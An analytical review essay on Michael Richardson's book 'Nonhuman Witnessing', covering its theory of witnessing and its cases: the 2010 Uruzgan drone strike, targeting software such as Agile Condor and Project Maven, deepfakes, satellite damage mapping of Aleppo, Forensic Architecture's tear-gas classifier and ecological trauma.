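# Michael Richardson's "Nonhuman Witnessing": its argument, its cases and its reception

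## What the book claims and where its ideas come from

*Nonhuman Witnessing*, by Michael Richardson, is a work of media theory about bearing witness to violence. Its subtitle is *War, Data, and Ecology after the End of the World*. Richardson's central claim is that things other than people can witness events. He argues that a drone, a machine learning algorithm or a stretch of ground where a state tested nuclear bombs can do more than hold evidence for someone to interpret later. Duke University Press published the book in February 2024, in a series edited by the theorists Erin Manning and Brian Massumi, and it is free to read online.

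Richardson is an Associate Professor in Media at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, where he co-directs the Media Futures Hub and the Autonomous Media Lab. He is also a Chief Investigator at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, according to its profile page, *Michael Richardson*. His earlier book, *Gestures of Testimony* (2016), examined torture and trauma in literature and how far words can represent them. *Nonhuman Witnessing* grew out of two visits to the Freie Universität in Berlin. On the first, in 2017, Jonas Bens asked him whether drones might become nonhuman witnesses. On the second, a year later, Richardson gave a paper that began to answer the question, and Jan Slaby asked whether it would become a book. The Australian Research Council then gave him A$363,182 for a project called "Drone Witnessing", which ran from 2019 to 2021, according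 to his UNSW staff page, *Associate Professor Michael Richardson*.

### Witnessing, seeing, evidence and testimony

Witnessing, as Richardson uses the word, differs from perception, evidence and testimony. Suppose a woman at a bus stop sees a policeman break a man's arm. Seeing it is only perception, and she could look away and forget. The X-ray of the arm is evidence, which a doctor has to read before it supports any claim. What she later tells a court is testimony. Witnessing comes before that testimony and involves more than seeing, because the event has registered on her and this calls for a response.

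Other scholars draw parts of this distinction. Tait (2011), in *Bearing Witness, Journalism and Moral Responsibility*, complained that writers on the news media conflate eyewitnessing with bearing witness, which involves more than seeing. Givoni, in *The Ethics of Witnessing*, describes a widening gap between being present at an event and being a witness. The English word "witness" adds to the confusion because it can mean the person, the statement or what an audience does on hearing it. Mortensen, in *Unintentional news icon*, quotes a sentence from the media theorist John Durham Peters that uses the word in all three senses. Richardson keeps to the gerund, "witnessing", because he wants to describe a process. He discusses the figure of "the witness" mainly to dismantle it.

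### A short history of the witness

Richardson begins in the courts of Athens and Rome, where, he writes, the wounded body counted as the most reliable witness and torture was therefore central to legal proceedings. The person tortured was often enslaved. The Greeks and Romans had less faith in torture than this suggests. A Greek owner could stop the interrogation and take the slave away, and people in both societies doubted that torture got at the truth. Still, it let a court take words from someone it gave no standing as a speaker, and that pattern recurs later in the history he tells.

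Richardson's next example is the deodand, an object that English law held responsible for a death. He quotes the scholar Su Ballard's remark that objects have become one more group of silenced witnesses since Britain abolished the deodand in 1846. According to Hansard, Lord Campbell explained when he introduced the abolition bill in February 1845 that any movable property that had immediately caused a death went to the Crown. An ox that gored a man was forfeit. If a man fell from his horse into a mill-race and the wheel killed him, the Crown could take both horse and wheel. Campbell insisted that none of this punished the owner, who would lose his sword even if someone else had taken it without permission and killed with it. Coroners' juries had nevertheless begun to use the rule against careless owners, which was one of his reasons for ending it. The statute, reproduced in Western Australian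 Legislation's *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)*, ended these forfeitures from 1 September 1846. English law attached consequences to objects, but nobody treated them as witnesses, so the deodand is a better precedent for holding objects responsible than for letting them testify.

Experimental science introduced another kind of witness, the observer whose reports establish facts. Richardson takes his account of this figure largely from Donna Haraway, the feminist theorist of science, who calls him the "gentleman-witness". This witness gained authority through a show of modesty, claiming to add no opinion or bias of his own, so that the facts seemed to come straight from the objects. The role excluded women and presented one kind of observer's viewpoint as neutral.

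Print, radio and television then let people witness events from far away. Testimony always passes from someone who was there to someone who was not, and the listener cannot check the words against the experience. Peters called this difficulty the "veracity gap". Distance adds to the doubt. Richardson argues that even live broadcasting, which lets viewers watch an event as it happens, may not close the gap, because the picture may be incomplete and, with deepfakes (video that software fabricates), the person on screen may not exist.

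Among media scholars' earlier ideas, "media witnessing" is probably the closest to Richardson's position. Paul Frosh and Amit Pinchevski define it as witnessing performed "in, by and through" the media. In *Media Witnessing and the Ripeness of Time*, Frosh and Pinchevski (2014) explain that witnesses appear in media reports, that media themselves may bear witness, and that audiences become witnesses through media. Richardson objects that research in this field still reserves ethical and political standing for human beings. That may be fair to the field as a whole, but Frosh and Pinchevski's definition already allowed for the possibility that a camera could bear witness.

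### The argument, step by step

Richardson begins his argument with which people have counted as witnesses in this history. He draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who uses "Man" to name the standard human being of Western thought, a bourgeois European figure that "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself". In the Renaissance this figure was Christian and middle class, and nineteenth-century scientists redefined it in biological terms. Richardson adds that Man was also the model for the witness, a figure he calls Man the Witness. Enslaved, Indigenous and Black people, and often women and people without property, could not testify, either because a rule barred them or because they feared retaliation. Their bodies could still be punished, as slaves' bodies had been in Athens.

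The history of exclusion explains why Richardson distrusts the human witness, but it does not yet show that a thing could witness. On its own, it supports a simpler remedy than his, which would be to let everybody testify. He recognizes that one could also keep witnessing for humans and find new concepts for new crises. He prefers to change the old concept, and part of his reason is frankly strategic. He argues that so much Western knowledge and politics rests on witnessing that revising its vocabulary could alter how people relate to everything else.

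Richardson next considers violence that a human witness cannot perceive. A bystander can watch a beating, but not the climate warming or radiation damaging a body over decades. A person whose phone data marks them out for a missile strike cannot see the analysis behind it. Richardson groups the current forms of such harm under war, ecological catastrophe and what he calls algorithmic enclosure, in which computer systems absorb daily life, recording and steering it. He thinks the three reinforce one another and gives the example of Amazon, whose algorithms direct its warehouse workers, whose cloud services support the US military and whose devices depend on mined lithium.

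Richardson's definition of violence is somewhat strained. He calls it purposive harm and follows Hannah Arendt in separating it from force, so that a police killing is violence and a volcanic eruption is not. Yet he also wants to include structural violence, the harm that economic and colonial orders do through institutions, and he grants that it has no obvious originating agent. It is hard to say, for example, whose purpose a melting glacier serves. He could reply that somebody profits from the coal that contributes to the melting, and this seems to be what he has in mind when he calls violence instrumental, but then he is using "purposive" more loosely than it appears.

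Richardson argues that witnessing is a relation in which something registers an event, the registering forms an address to others, and the address demands a response. If witnessing were a mental faculty, only creatures with minds could do it, but a relation can also include things without minds. Even a survivor speaking in court needs air to carry the sound to listeners. Richardson concludes from this account that witnessing has always been nonhuman.

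The example of the air shows only that human testimony depends on nonhuman things, which hardly anyone would deny. Richardson's bolder claim depends on his full definition. He defines nonhuman witnessing as material and technical relations, particular to a medium and a situation, that produce knowledge, responsibilities, and ethical and political forms in ways that "can include but neither require nor privilege human actors". This definition rests on the premise that materials and devices register and communicate experience before anybody translates it into signs, and that this can be witnessing in its own right.

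Nonhuman witnessing need not be good, since a soldier can witness a massacre that he is committing, and an algorithm that helps to guide a drone strike is in Richardson's terms a witness-perpetrator. He offers no checklist for telling witnessing from mere registering, because he thinks one would obscure the differences between media and between places. He also allows that witnessing may go on all the time without us, but says the much more significant instances are those that seem to address human beings and demand something of them. This last point makes the theory less radical than its title, because people are no longer the only witnesses but are still the ones who have to respond. When UNSW, his university, interviewed him for *To navigate the modern world, we need to redefine what it means*, Richardson similarly saw no need to value human or nonhuman witnesses over each other, and said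 legal reform was not the main aim.

### What he takes from other thinkers

The premise that matter registers and communicates experience comes from a line of philosophy that treats processes and relations as more basic than separate things. Richardson traces his own roots to Gilles Deleuze, the French philosopher of becoming, and more specifically to Brian Massumi, who built on Deleuze and co-edits the series in which the book appears. He borrows a theory of affect from Massumi. Affect is close to emotion in ordinary English, but here it means the capacity of bodies to affect and be affected, at varying intensities, and a "body" can be a plant, a text, a database or a drone. An infrared sensor that changes state when heat reaches it is therefore in an affective relation with whatever gave off the heat. This vocabulary makes it fairly natural to say that the sensor takes part in witnessing,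 but Richardson gives no separate argument for it to readers who don't accept it. He presents it as an intellectual debt more than as a thesis to prove.

Richardson also takes the term "ontopower" from Massumi, meaning the power to bring into being. Political theory already had terms for power that manages living populations (biopower) and power that decides who may die (necropower). Ontopower acts earlier, on what is only starting to take shape. Richardson's example is a drone strike on unidentified people, ordered because software found a "signature" in their phone calls and movements that the military treats as hostile. The strike kills them over a threat that has not materialised and perhaps never would have. This strengthens his case against relying on human witnesses alone, because the software's analysis and the decision to strike both come before there is anything for a bystander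 to see.

Richardson takes the structure of address and response from the philosopher Kelly Oliver. In her book *Witnessing*, she argues that people become subjects through their ability to address others and respond to them, which she calls "address-ability" and "response-ability". She holds that a self forms because others witness it, so oppression both injures people and attacks the capacity to witness on which being a subject depends. Richardson values this account partly because Oliver does not reduce witnessing to testimony about trauma, which lets him treat it as a way of making and changing relations in general.

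But Oliver reserves witnessing for humans, on the grounds that an object cannot speak or gesture and so cannot address anyone. Richardson keeps her structure and drops the restriction, provided we understand address and response outside their familiar human frames. But if "address" comes to mean only that a thing has an effect that somebody ought to heed, then scorched earth can address us, and the word has lost the feature that led Oliver to choose it.

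First Nations thought gives Richardson a different starting point that needs no such extension. He refers to traditions in which animals, plants, rocks and water are forms of life with agency and inherent rights. He writes as a settler on the unceded land of the Bidjigal and Gadigal peoples in Sydney, and he is wary of appropriating these traditions as academics often have. He says he studies them and looks for resonances with Deleuze and Massumi without laying claim to them. The traditions show that excluding the nonhuman is a feature of one narrow strand of European philosophy, not of all human thought. It is harder to judge how deep the resonances go, because a theory of relations between bodies of any kind is rather different from a people's knowledge of its own country.

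### After the end of the world

The subtitle owes most to Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar and activist. Whyte points out that Indigenous peoples have already suffered under colonialism what many non-Indigenous people dread from climate change, such as collapsing ecosystems, forced relocation and the break-up of cultures. They live in what Whyte calls "ancestral dystopias", conditions their ancestors would have seen as an apocalyptic future. In Australia, Richardson dates the beginning of the end to James Cook's arrival in 1770 and the landing of the First Fleet in 1788. He drafted the introduction during the 2019 bushfires, when everyone around him was talking about apocalypse, and he found it bitterly ironic to have that conversation on Aboriginal land.

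So the date that "after" refers to varies, because which world has ended, and who ended it, depends on who is speaking. Richardson also uses "the end of the world" to mean the collapse of the belief that there is one world, which a single neutral observer could in principle know. The modest scientist and the sworn eyewitness belonged to that view. He replaces it with a "pluriverse", a term he shares with the anthropologists Marisol de la Cadena and Mario Blaser, in which many worlds and ways of knowing exist side by side and none is the standard for judging the others. He hopes for a politics that begins with communication between worlds that may never fully understand each other.

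Richardson draws on Whyte but recognizes that Whyte's criticism of crisis talk fits awkwardly in a book so full of crises. Whyte warns that governments have long used talk of emergency to override Indigenous people, and that some now take tribal land for wind farms in the name of the climate. Richardson responds by treating crisis as a lasting condition that affects people unequally, with no normal order to restore.

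Richardson organises the chapters around four concepts. The chapter on war covers violent mediation, which is sensing and processing that does harm through the way it classifies or targets. The chapter on algorithms covers machinic affect, the relations of varying intensity within technical systems and between those systems and people. In the chapter on damaged environments, he develops ecological trauma, a rupture in the relations between human and nonhuman life rather than an injury to one person's mind. The last chapter covers radical absence, the forceful presence of something lost, which digital networks and other infrastructures can produce. Richardson says that the four concepts do not add up to a unified theory, and that a case may involve one without the others. He begins with war because he arrives at data and climate through it.

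## Drones, targeting software and deepfakes

Richardson opens the book with an American air strike in Afghanistan, his clearest example of devices that register violence while helping to commit it. In the early hours of 21 February 2010, US special forces flew to Khod, in Uruzgan province, to go after a Taliban leader. Three vehicles carrying Afghan civilians were on the road nearby. The geographer Derek Gregory, whose work Richardson relies on, reconstructed the strike that followed in a series of essays. The first, Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, observes that many of the most powerful critics of drone warfare have written about this same strike. One reason is that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained the military's investigation, which runs to more than 2,000 pages and includes a transcript of the drone crew talking to commanders on the ground.

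### From the camera to the missiles

The soldiers' helicopters took off at 02:45 with a gunship as escort, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020). Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts that by 05:31 the gunship was running out of fuel, and its commander warned that it could stay at most five more minutes without a target to fire on. A Predator drone was also overhead.

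At 06:15 the vehicles stopped and the passengers got out to pray. The Predator's infrared camera recorded heat, so people and engines appeared as white shapes that ran together on a grey background. The video went by satellite to Ramstein Air Base in Germany, then by cable under the Atlantic to the crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Image analysts in Florida were watching too. The soldiers in Khod had to rely on what other people told them about the video, because the connections there could not deliver it.

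The crew mentioned children. The soldiers asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers, and the camera operator replied that they looked more like adolescents, according to Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011). The pilot suggested early teens. Richardson describes how the blurred figures were soon labelled "military-aged males", which made them possible targets. When the convoy headed away from Khod, one of the crew took this for an attempt to outflank the soldiers.

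The Predator had only one missile, so commanders sent two Kiowa helicopters. Shortly after nine o'clock the helicopters fired two Hellfire missiles, which the drone's laser guided to the first and third vehicles. The crew then switched to colour video and saw women and, eventually, children.

Richardson reports that the Pentagon counted 16 dead, including three children, while the villagers counted 23, including two boys named Daoud and Murtaza. *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, a Lawrence Journal-World article on the release of the military's own report later in 2010, says the investigators also counted 23 dead. It adds that the strike wounded another 12 people, including a woman and three children, so Richardson may have counted three wounded children among the dead.

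### Violent mediation

Richardson uses the term "violent mediation" for the harm that a process does by what it cuts out or how it classifies. His examples include mugshots, colonial land registers and pesticides, but his main case is what happened between the camera and the missiles in Uruzgan. The camera reduced people to patches of heat, the network delivered the picture to some viewers and not to others, and military vocabulary turned the patches into men of fighting age. Richardson argues that drone systems tend to make their users less cautious when the picture is poor, because the users treat missing detail as a sign of threat. *The Testimony of Drones*, his essay in the Sydney Review of Books, similarly describes drones as taking part in the events they observe.

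The military's investigators offered a simpler explanation, blaming "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the Predator's operators. The operators were inexperienced and had ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was civilian, according to CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*. The investigators also criticised the special operations headquarters, which at first refused to report that civilians had probably died even though the drone's video showed women and children at the scene, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*.

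This is awkward for Richardson, because if the crew ignored signs of civilians, the camera had not removed those signs. He can answer that violent mediation includes the crew and their vocabulary as well as the camera, and that the investigators also traced failures of transmission. I think this fairly answers the charge that he leaves people out, but it makes the concept too broad to help anyone decide whether a sharper camera, a working video link to Khod or a less aggressive crew would have saved the passengers.

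Richardson counts the drone as a witness, though a hostile one, and acknowledges that it sees poorly. When a missile lands, the flash and heat overwhelm the drone's cameras and the screen goes white, so the explosion is missing from the record. The pictures also reach the crew two to six seconds late.

### What Agile Condor passes on

One operator compared the view from a drone to looking through a soda straw. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, responded by funding cameras that could cover a large part of a city at once. One of them, ARGUS-IS, combined 368 sensors into a 1.8-billion-pixel camera that could film up to ten square miles. It produced far more video than the military's networks could carry or its analysts could watch.

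Agile Condor is an attempt to deal with the surplus on the aircraft itself. It is a computer in a pod that hangs under a drone's wing in place of one missile. The contractor SRC built it for the Air Force Research Laboratory and delivered the first pod in 2016, according to The War Zone's *Reaper Drone Flies With Podded AI*. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Successfully Demonstrates High-Powered Computing at the Edge* (2020) announced the pod's first flight on a Reaper, the Predator's larger successor.

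The pod takes in video, infrared and radar images. Onboard machine learning software detects, identifies and tracks objects. The pod then transmits only the imagery that scores above some threshold of interest, which saves bandwidth and analysts' time. FlightGlobal describes the result as a computer that proposes targets to human commanders. The computer cannot order a strike. Richardson worries about the step before the order, because commanders choose among the things the software has flagged. They may never see the ordinary life around those things, whereas the analysts in Uruzgan at least had the whole video.

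An earlier plan for the pod gave people a smaller role. In *Agile Condor*, their slides for the Air Force Research Laboratory, Barnell and Raymond (2015) describe a drone that uses the pod's results to avoid a threat when its GPS and communications have degraded or failed. This use is defensive, but it means the designers had in mind an aircraft that would act on the software's output when nobody could check it.

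The developers published a series of technical papers between 2015 and 2020. Richardson reports that their prototypes recognised objects with more than 90% accuracy, depending on the setup. One set of test images came from ordinary optical satellites, and another came from a 1995 military radar collection with far lower resolution than later sensors provide. Richardson rightly concludes that the papers give no indication of how the pod would perform in practice.

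Even a modern test with the same score would leave much unknown about how the software performs. Suppose a drone flies over a city with 10,000 vehicles, ten of which carry weapons, and the software classifies any vehicle correctly 90% of the time. It would find nine of the ten armed vehicles but also flag 999 harmless ones. Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the software will then miss more real threats. Readers cannot tell from an accuracy figure alone how the engineers balanced these two kinds of error.

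Aviation Today (2020) reported that the Air Force planned classified tests for the year after the Reaper flight. Richardson has no operational details, so he turns to a two-minute promotional video by SRC. In it, a computer-generated Reaper flies over a city at night to a techno soundtrack. The pod detects a man with a rocket launcher near a convoy, zooms in and matches his face with 98% confidence. Commanders divert the convoy and send helicopters to arrest him, and nobody gets hurt.

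Richardson notices that the published papers never mention face recognition, and that the video doesn't explain how the software connected the man to the convoy. He reads the video as a fantasy of bloodless control, which is a convincing account of the video itself. He also says that Agile Condor produces targets as well as finding them, an example of the ontopower he takes from Massumi. The video is an advertisement, so it can show what the company thought the Air Force wanted to buy, but it is weak evidence of what the pod does. The pod's filtering supports his claim better. General Atomics and the laboratory openly describe filtering as the pod's purpose, and it does shape what a commander can choose to attack.

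### Project Maven

Project Maven applied the same idea to the video that drones were already sending back. Robert Work, the US Deputy Defense Secretary, set it up in April 2017 under the name Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. Its first job was to detect and classify objects in footage from the drones watching Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Defence officials had told *Wired* that nobody had reviewed 99% of the military's drone video. The software was initially meant to recognise 38 classes of object, count them within an area and follow selected ones. To train it, contractors paid online pieceworkers to draw labelled boxes around objects in unclassified pictures, while military analysts labelled the classified pictures.

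Google was an early partner in the Pentagon's Project Maven. The website Gizmodo broke the news of its involvement in March 2018. Staff protested for months, and in June Google told them it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in February 2025. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Richardson gets the chronology of Google's exit wrong. He writes that the news spread inside the company in June 2018, reached Gizmodo a week later and drove Google out within days.

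Richardson's main argument about Maven is that people must decide what to label as a threat before software can learn to find one. In Afghanistan, where many men carry guns, the category of "military-aged male" already makes an ordinary meeting look suspicious. He cites the 2011 drone strike on a council at Datta Khel, in Pakistan, which killed 44 people. He adds that Maven's team reportedly made artificial scenes to train threat detection because it had too little real footage, and that the designers of such scenes must choose how the enemy dresses and moves.

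I think this is the most persuasive part of his discussion of targeting software, although it goes further than the evidence on Maven supports. The 38 classes were types of object, and finding a truck is different from judging its driver hostile. The training data for threats is also secret, so Richardson can show how prejudice could enter the system but not that it did.

### Machinic affect and the hidden layers

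Richardson uses the term "machinic affect" to describe what happens inside such software without attributing a mind to it. The term extends Massumi's concept of affect to technical systems and their interactions with people. It has a fairly literal meaning in the case of an image classifier, though the idea sounds mystical.

Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which slide a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across a picture. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers in the filter by the brightness of the pixels beneath and adds up the results. A filter with −1s on the left and 1s on the right gives zero on a blank wall, where the two sides cancel out, and a large number where a dark area meets a bright one on its right. The results form a map of strong and weak responses. The next layer applies its own filters to that map, and so on until the last layer produces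 a score for each class, such as "truck". During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers in the filters to reduce the network's errors.

These responses are intensities, and each layer acts on the next. Richardson's example is film of a US drone strike on a wedding procession in Yemen in December 2013, which killed a dozen people. The film would have no meaning to a classifier as a wedding or a killing, and would only resemble some training images more than others. "Machinic affect" is a reasonable name for this, though someone who already understands filters and scores may not learn much from it. Richardson also thinks such relations can become witnessing when they single out something that demands action. A large number in the last layer does not settle whether targeting software passes a fair test of witnessing.

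Richardson makes a stronger claim about the layers when he discusses a classifier that recognises tear-gas canisters. He writes that what happens within each layer cannot be put into representational form and "eludes cognition". In a note, he concedes that some researchers are working on explainable AI, but says this is far from the norm.

This is too strong as a general statement about neural networks. Anyone who has the model can read every number in it. Working out what the numbers do is hard, but researchers have had some success. In vision networks, they have identified groups of filters that detect curves and have written working replacements by hand. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, traced how one of its language models named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They identified internal activity that represented Texas as a step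 in the computation. They confirmed this by replacing it with activity that represented California, which changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento.

The same researchers said that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Richardson is therefore right that much of what networks do remains obscure, but wrong to treat them as inherently beyond understanding. Outsiders also cannot examine the models used in Agile Condor or Maven because the military keeps them secret, but a change of policy could remedy that.

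### Deepfakes as false witnesses

Unlike a targeting system, which starts from something in front of a camera, a deepfake can present an event that never took place. In December 2017 the journalist Samantha Cole reported on a pornographic video that appeared to show the actress Gal Gadot. A Reddit user called "deepfakes" had used machine learning to put Gadot's face on another woman's body. Richardson writes that more than 99% of documented deepfakes put women's faces into pornography. He calls the technique algorithmic false witness because it produces images that make claims about the world while weakening the trust people need to establish facts from video.

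Richardson explains deepfakes mainly through generative adversarial networks, which he considers the most effective method. One network makes an image, a second compares it with real photographs and classifies it as real or fake, and both improve as they compete. Richardson describes how such a pair would produce the Gadot video, but he also quotes the video's maker, whose description indicates a different method. The maker distorted hundreds of pictures of one face and trained a network to restore them. Given a different face, the network would process it as another distorted picture and redraw it as the face it was trained on.

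An autoencoder compresses a face into a short numerical description of features such as pose and expression, then rebuilds a particular person's face from that description. It doesn't need a second network to evaluate its output. Early face-swapping programs used autoencoders, though later ones often added an adversarial network to sharpen the result.

Most leading video generators now use a third method, diffusion. Engineers add noise to existing videos and train a network to remove it. The trained model can then start from pure noise and follow a written description to produce a scene that no camera filmed, whereas the Gadot video required existing footage of somebody. Diffusion helps Richardson's argument more than his mistake about the early method hurts it. He predicted that disputes over images would be less about what a picture means and more about how it was made, and many people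 now ask how a surprising video was made before they ask anything else.

The phrase "false witness" fits less well with his own theory, in which witnessing begins when something registers an event. Here there was no event to register. It would be more natural to say that people can use the software to bear false witness, as they can use a forged letter.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation in New York that trains activists to use video, warns that deepfakes can make false events look real and can leave people unable to prove that real ones happened. Richardson reports that WITNESS considers the second danger more serious. A soldier filmed shooting a prisoner can say that the film is a deepfake, and the people who risked their lives to record it then have to prove that it is not.

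### Madiha Tahir's objection

Survivors of drone strikes had trouble being believed long before that. The photographer Noor Behram has documented the dead, the bereaved and the missile fragments in Waziristan, in north-west Pakistan, since 2007, and supporters of the drone war often dismiss his pictures. Madiha Tahir, who has written about the war there, makes a complaint that bears directly on Richardson's project. She writes that everything seems to be witnessing and testifying these days "except the people whose family members and neighbors have been blown to bits".

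Richardson quotes this and replies that he does not mean to push those people aside. He calls making them heard more loudly and in more places a vital task. But he thinks their testimony alone cannot deal with this kind of war, for two reasons. First, courts and human rights organisations expect a certain kind of story from a certain kind of victim, and survivors shape their accounts to fit. Second, a survivor can describe the explosion but not the phone data, software and chat messages that led to it. He argues that a forum that accepts only human witnesses can treat the drone as no more than evidence.

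The second reason is a good one for investigating drones, but it does not show why calling them evidence would be inadequate. The Uruzgan investigators treated the video and transcripts as evidence, and that was enough to expose the crew's errors and the headquarters' reluctance to report the deaths.

Tahir's complaint is also about attention, and Richardson's chapter partly supports her on this. Much of its account of life under drones comes from people interviewed by researchers from Stanford and New York University. One man compares the drones to mosquitoes because he can hear them even when he can't see them. Others describe giving up funerals and evening visits for fear that a gathering would draw a missile. No sensor in the book supplies anything comparable. Yet Richardson himself notes that the best-known record of the Uruzgan strike is the transcript of the drone crew. The only survivor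 he names is Nasim, a mechanic, who remembered the wrecked vehicles and a headless body.

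## Satellite maps, image classifiers, damaged landscapes and absences

The kinds of sensors and software that armies use to find targets can also help document what armies and companies have done. Richardson's first example comes from Aleppo, in northern Syria, where government forces and rebels fought from 2012 to 2016. He puts the number of civilians killed at 31,273. Bandarin's *The Destruction of Aleppo* gives more than 25,000 casualties, which may include the wounded. Outsiders following the destruction as it happened relied heavily on satellites.

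### Finding damage in Aleppo

In January 2016 Laura Kurgan's team at Columbia University launched an interactive map of the city. It combines sharp satellite images with damage reports from the United Nations and human rights organisations, according to the Center for Spatial Research's *Conflict Urbanism*. The center's *Remote Sensing Urban Damage* describes how the team then tried to detect damage automatically.

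Until then, analysts at the UN and Human Rights Watch had mostly compared pairs of commercial images by eye. Such images are expensive, so the analysts used few of them. The UN's two damage maps of Aleppo drew on only five images, and some of the pairs analysts compared were taken more than 900 days apart. Kurgan's team used free images from Landsat, a US government programme designed to monitor things like forests and farmland. Two Landsat satellites each passed over Aleppo every 16 days and together collected 238 images between March 2011 and July 2016.

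Each pixel in these images covers a square of ground 15 metres across and has a brightness between 0 (black) and 255 (white). A paved road might score 62 and a concrete roof 94. The team removed clouds and their shadows, then compared each pixel with the same pixel 16 days later. Damaged buildings often became darker, while places that had lost their trees became brighter because pale ground showed through. Haze and the angle of the sun also affect brightness, so the team ignored any change below a set threshold.

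For example, many pixels along Castello Road, which supplied the rebel-held east of the city, changed sharply between 25 May and 10 June 2016. A detailed commercial image from 11 June showed major damage to an overpass there, and a video filmed from a car confirmed the damage.

The team needed those checks because a change in brightness shows only that the ground reflects light differently. Each pixel also covers 225 square metres, a little less than a tennis court, so a shell hole in one wall would hardly change its brightness. Sharper images would help, but Richardson explains that private satellites photograph only what customers order, and many human rights groups cannot afford to order much. For decades the US government also kept commercial images too coarse to show a human body. Images that coarse can also hide damage to buildings from missiles that don't start fires.

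Even a sharp picture of a ruin leaves out a great deal. Richardson cites the theorist Ariella Azoulay, who studied photographs of Berlin in 1945 that show wrecked apartment blocks but not the mass rape of women then going on in the city. He finds a similar gap in anti-government activists' drone video of Aleppo's empty streets, which leaves out the dead and the displaced.

Richardson counts the mapping project as nonhuman witnessing. The best reason to agree is that the satellites recorded the destruction on schedule, before anyone had thought of using Landsat to look for it. But the numbers became a record of damage only when people chose a threshold and compared the results with other pictures. Kurgan's ambition was more modest than Richardson's. She hoped the algorithm would direct "human eyes to the right places" in sharper images, according to NASA's *Laura Kurgan*.

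### Triple Chaser

Forensic Architecture, a research agency at Goldsmiths in London, used software for a similar task in *Triple Chaser*, which it made for the 2019 Whitney Biennial in New York. In November 2018, US border agents fired tear gas at civilians. Photographs showed that the Safariland Group had made many of the grenades, according to Praxis Films' *Triple-Chaser*. Safariland's owner, Warren Kanders, was vice chair of the Whitney Museum's board, and 95 of the museum's staff protested.

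The agency used its invitation to investigate him. According to Forensic Architecture's *Triple-Chaser* (2019), the agency's director, the architect Eyal Weizman, argued that arms traders improve their reputations by supporting culture and that the Biennial was a chance to reverse this. The agency and the filmmaker Laura Poitras made a short video about Safariland and a bullet manufacturer that another of Kanders's companies had bought. The video also explains how the agency was training software to find Safariland's Triple-Chaser grenade in online pictures. Manufacturers publish little about where they sell tear gas, so activists often trace it by looking for canisters in footage of protests.

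The agency needed about a thousand pictures of the grenade but found fewer than a hundred, according to Forensic Architecture's *Computer Vision in Triple Chaser* (2018), so it made the rest. Activists who had canisters filmed them from all sides, and the agency built a three-dimensional model from the videos. It then put the model into Unreal Engine, software for making video games, and varied the label, dirt, scratches, lighting and camera position to produce thousands of images. The agency also avoided the kind of hand-labelling that Project Maven needed, because the game engine already stored which pixels belonged to the canister.

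A classifier trained on synthetic images may learn the look of computer graphics and then fail on real photographs. To prevent this, the agency tried mixing in photographs of other objects and training the network to become worse at telling synthetic images from real ones. Richardson writes that the finished classifier could identify the canister from a partial image "with a high degree of accuracy". The agency is more cautious, calling the training "a work in progress" and saying it did not yet have full measurements of which methods worked best.

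Forensic Architecture at first stayed in the Biennial, as The Architect's Newspaper's *Forensic Architecture sets a high bar at the Whitney Biennial* (2019) noted, but in July 2019 it was among eight exhibitors who asked to withdraw. Kanders then resigned from the board, and Richardson reports that he later announced Safariland would sell the division that made tear gas. It is hard to say how much the classifier contributed, since staff and artists had been protesting for months.

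Richardson is more interested in what the classifier does before any person sees the result. Suppose a canister is visible for two seconds in an hour of protest footage that nobody has time to watch. The classifier connects the pixels in those frames with what it learned from the model canister, and picks the frames out. Nobody can use them as evidence that police fired Safariland's gas until the classifier has found them, and an expert might testify about them later still. Richardson concludes that the witnessing happens inside the software, through what he calls machinic affect, and turns a trace into evidence.

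This fairly describes how neglected footage can become useful, but it doesn't hold for evidence in general, because people had already identified Safariland's grenades at the border from ordinary photographs. Forensic Architecture's *Detecting Tear Gas* (2020) reports that a classifier the agency trained on a more common type of canister sometimes picked out garbage cans. A canister in a sales catalogue could also get a high score, even though nobody had been gassed. Because the classifier responds to a shape, a person has to establish that the shape belongs to an act of violence. The agency therefore built its system so that the classifier sorts footage for researchers to inspect.

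### Ecological trauma

The damage in Richardson's third chapter, unlike a canister with its maker's name on it, is spread across whole environments and may last for thousands of years. He calls its lasting effects ecological trauma, because the violence breaks relations among people, animals, plants, land and water. When a builder uproots a tree to make way for a road, the harm includes both the loss of the tree and what happens to everything that depended on it. The trauma is how that break continues to affect life afterwards.

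His first case is climate change in the Pacific. At a meeting of the region's leaders in Tuvalu in August 2019, Australia reportedly persuaded the others to weaken their declaration, which asked countries only to "reflect" on giving up coal. Fiji's prime minister, Frank Bainimarama, replied that watered-down language meant waterlogged homes, schools and ancestral burial grounds. The burial grounds help to explain why Richardson wants a concept wider than personal injury. When the sea covers a burial ground, it breaks a connection between the living, their dead and a particular piece of land, and a doctor could not find that injury by examining the islanders individually.

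Richardson also says that an ecology can suffer in the present from a catastrophe still to come. His example is places where large fires have become normal and the threat of the next one affects life between fires. This seems to combine two effects. People may dread the next fire, and a forest may lose its capacity to recover, so that the next fire does more harm. A forest can't feel dread, at least in the ordinary sense, but losing that capacity is a real injury whether or not anything feels it. Ecologists can already describe this injury without the word "trauma", which adds a judgement about responsibility. Richardson accepts that some plants need fire to flourish, and he reserves "ecological trauma" for damage connected with human violence.

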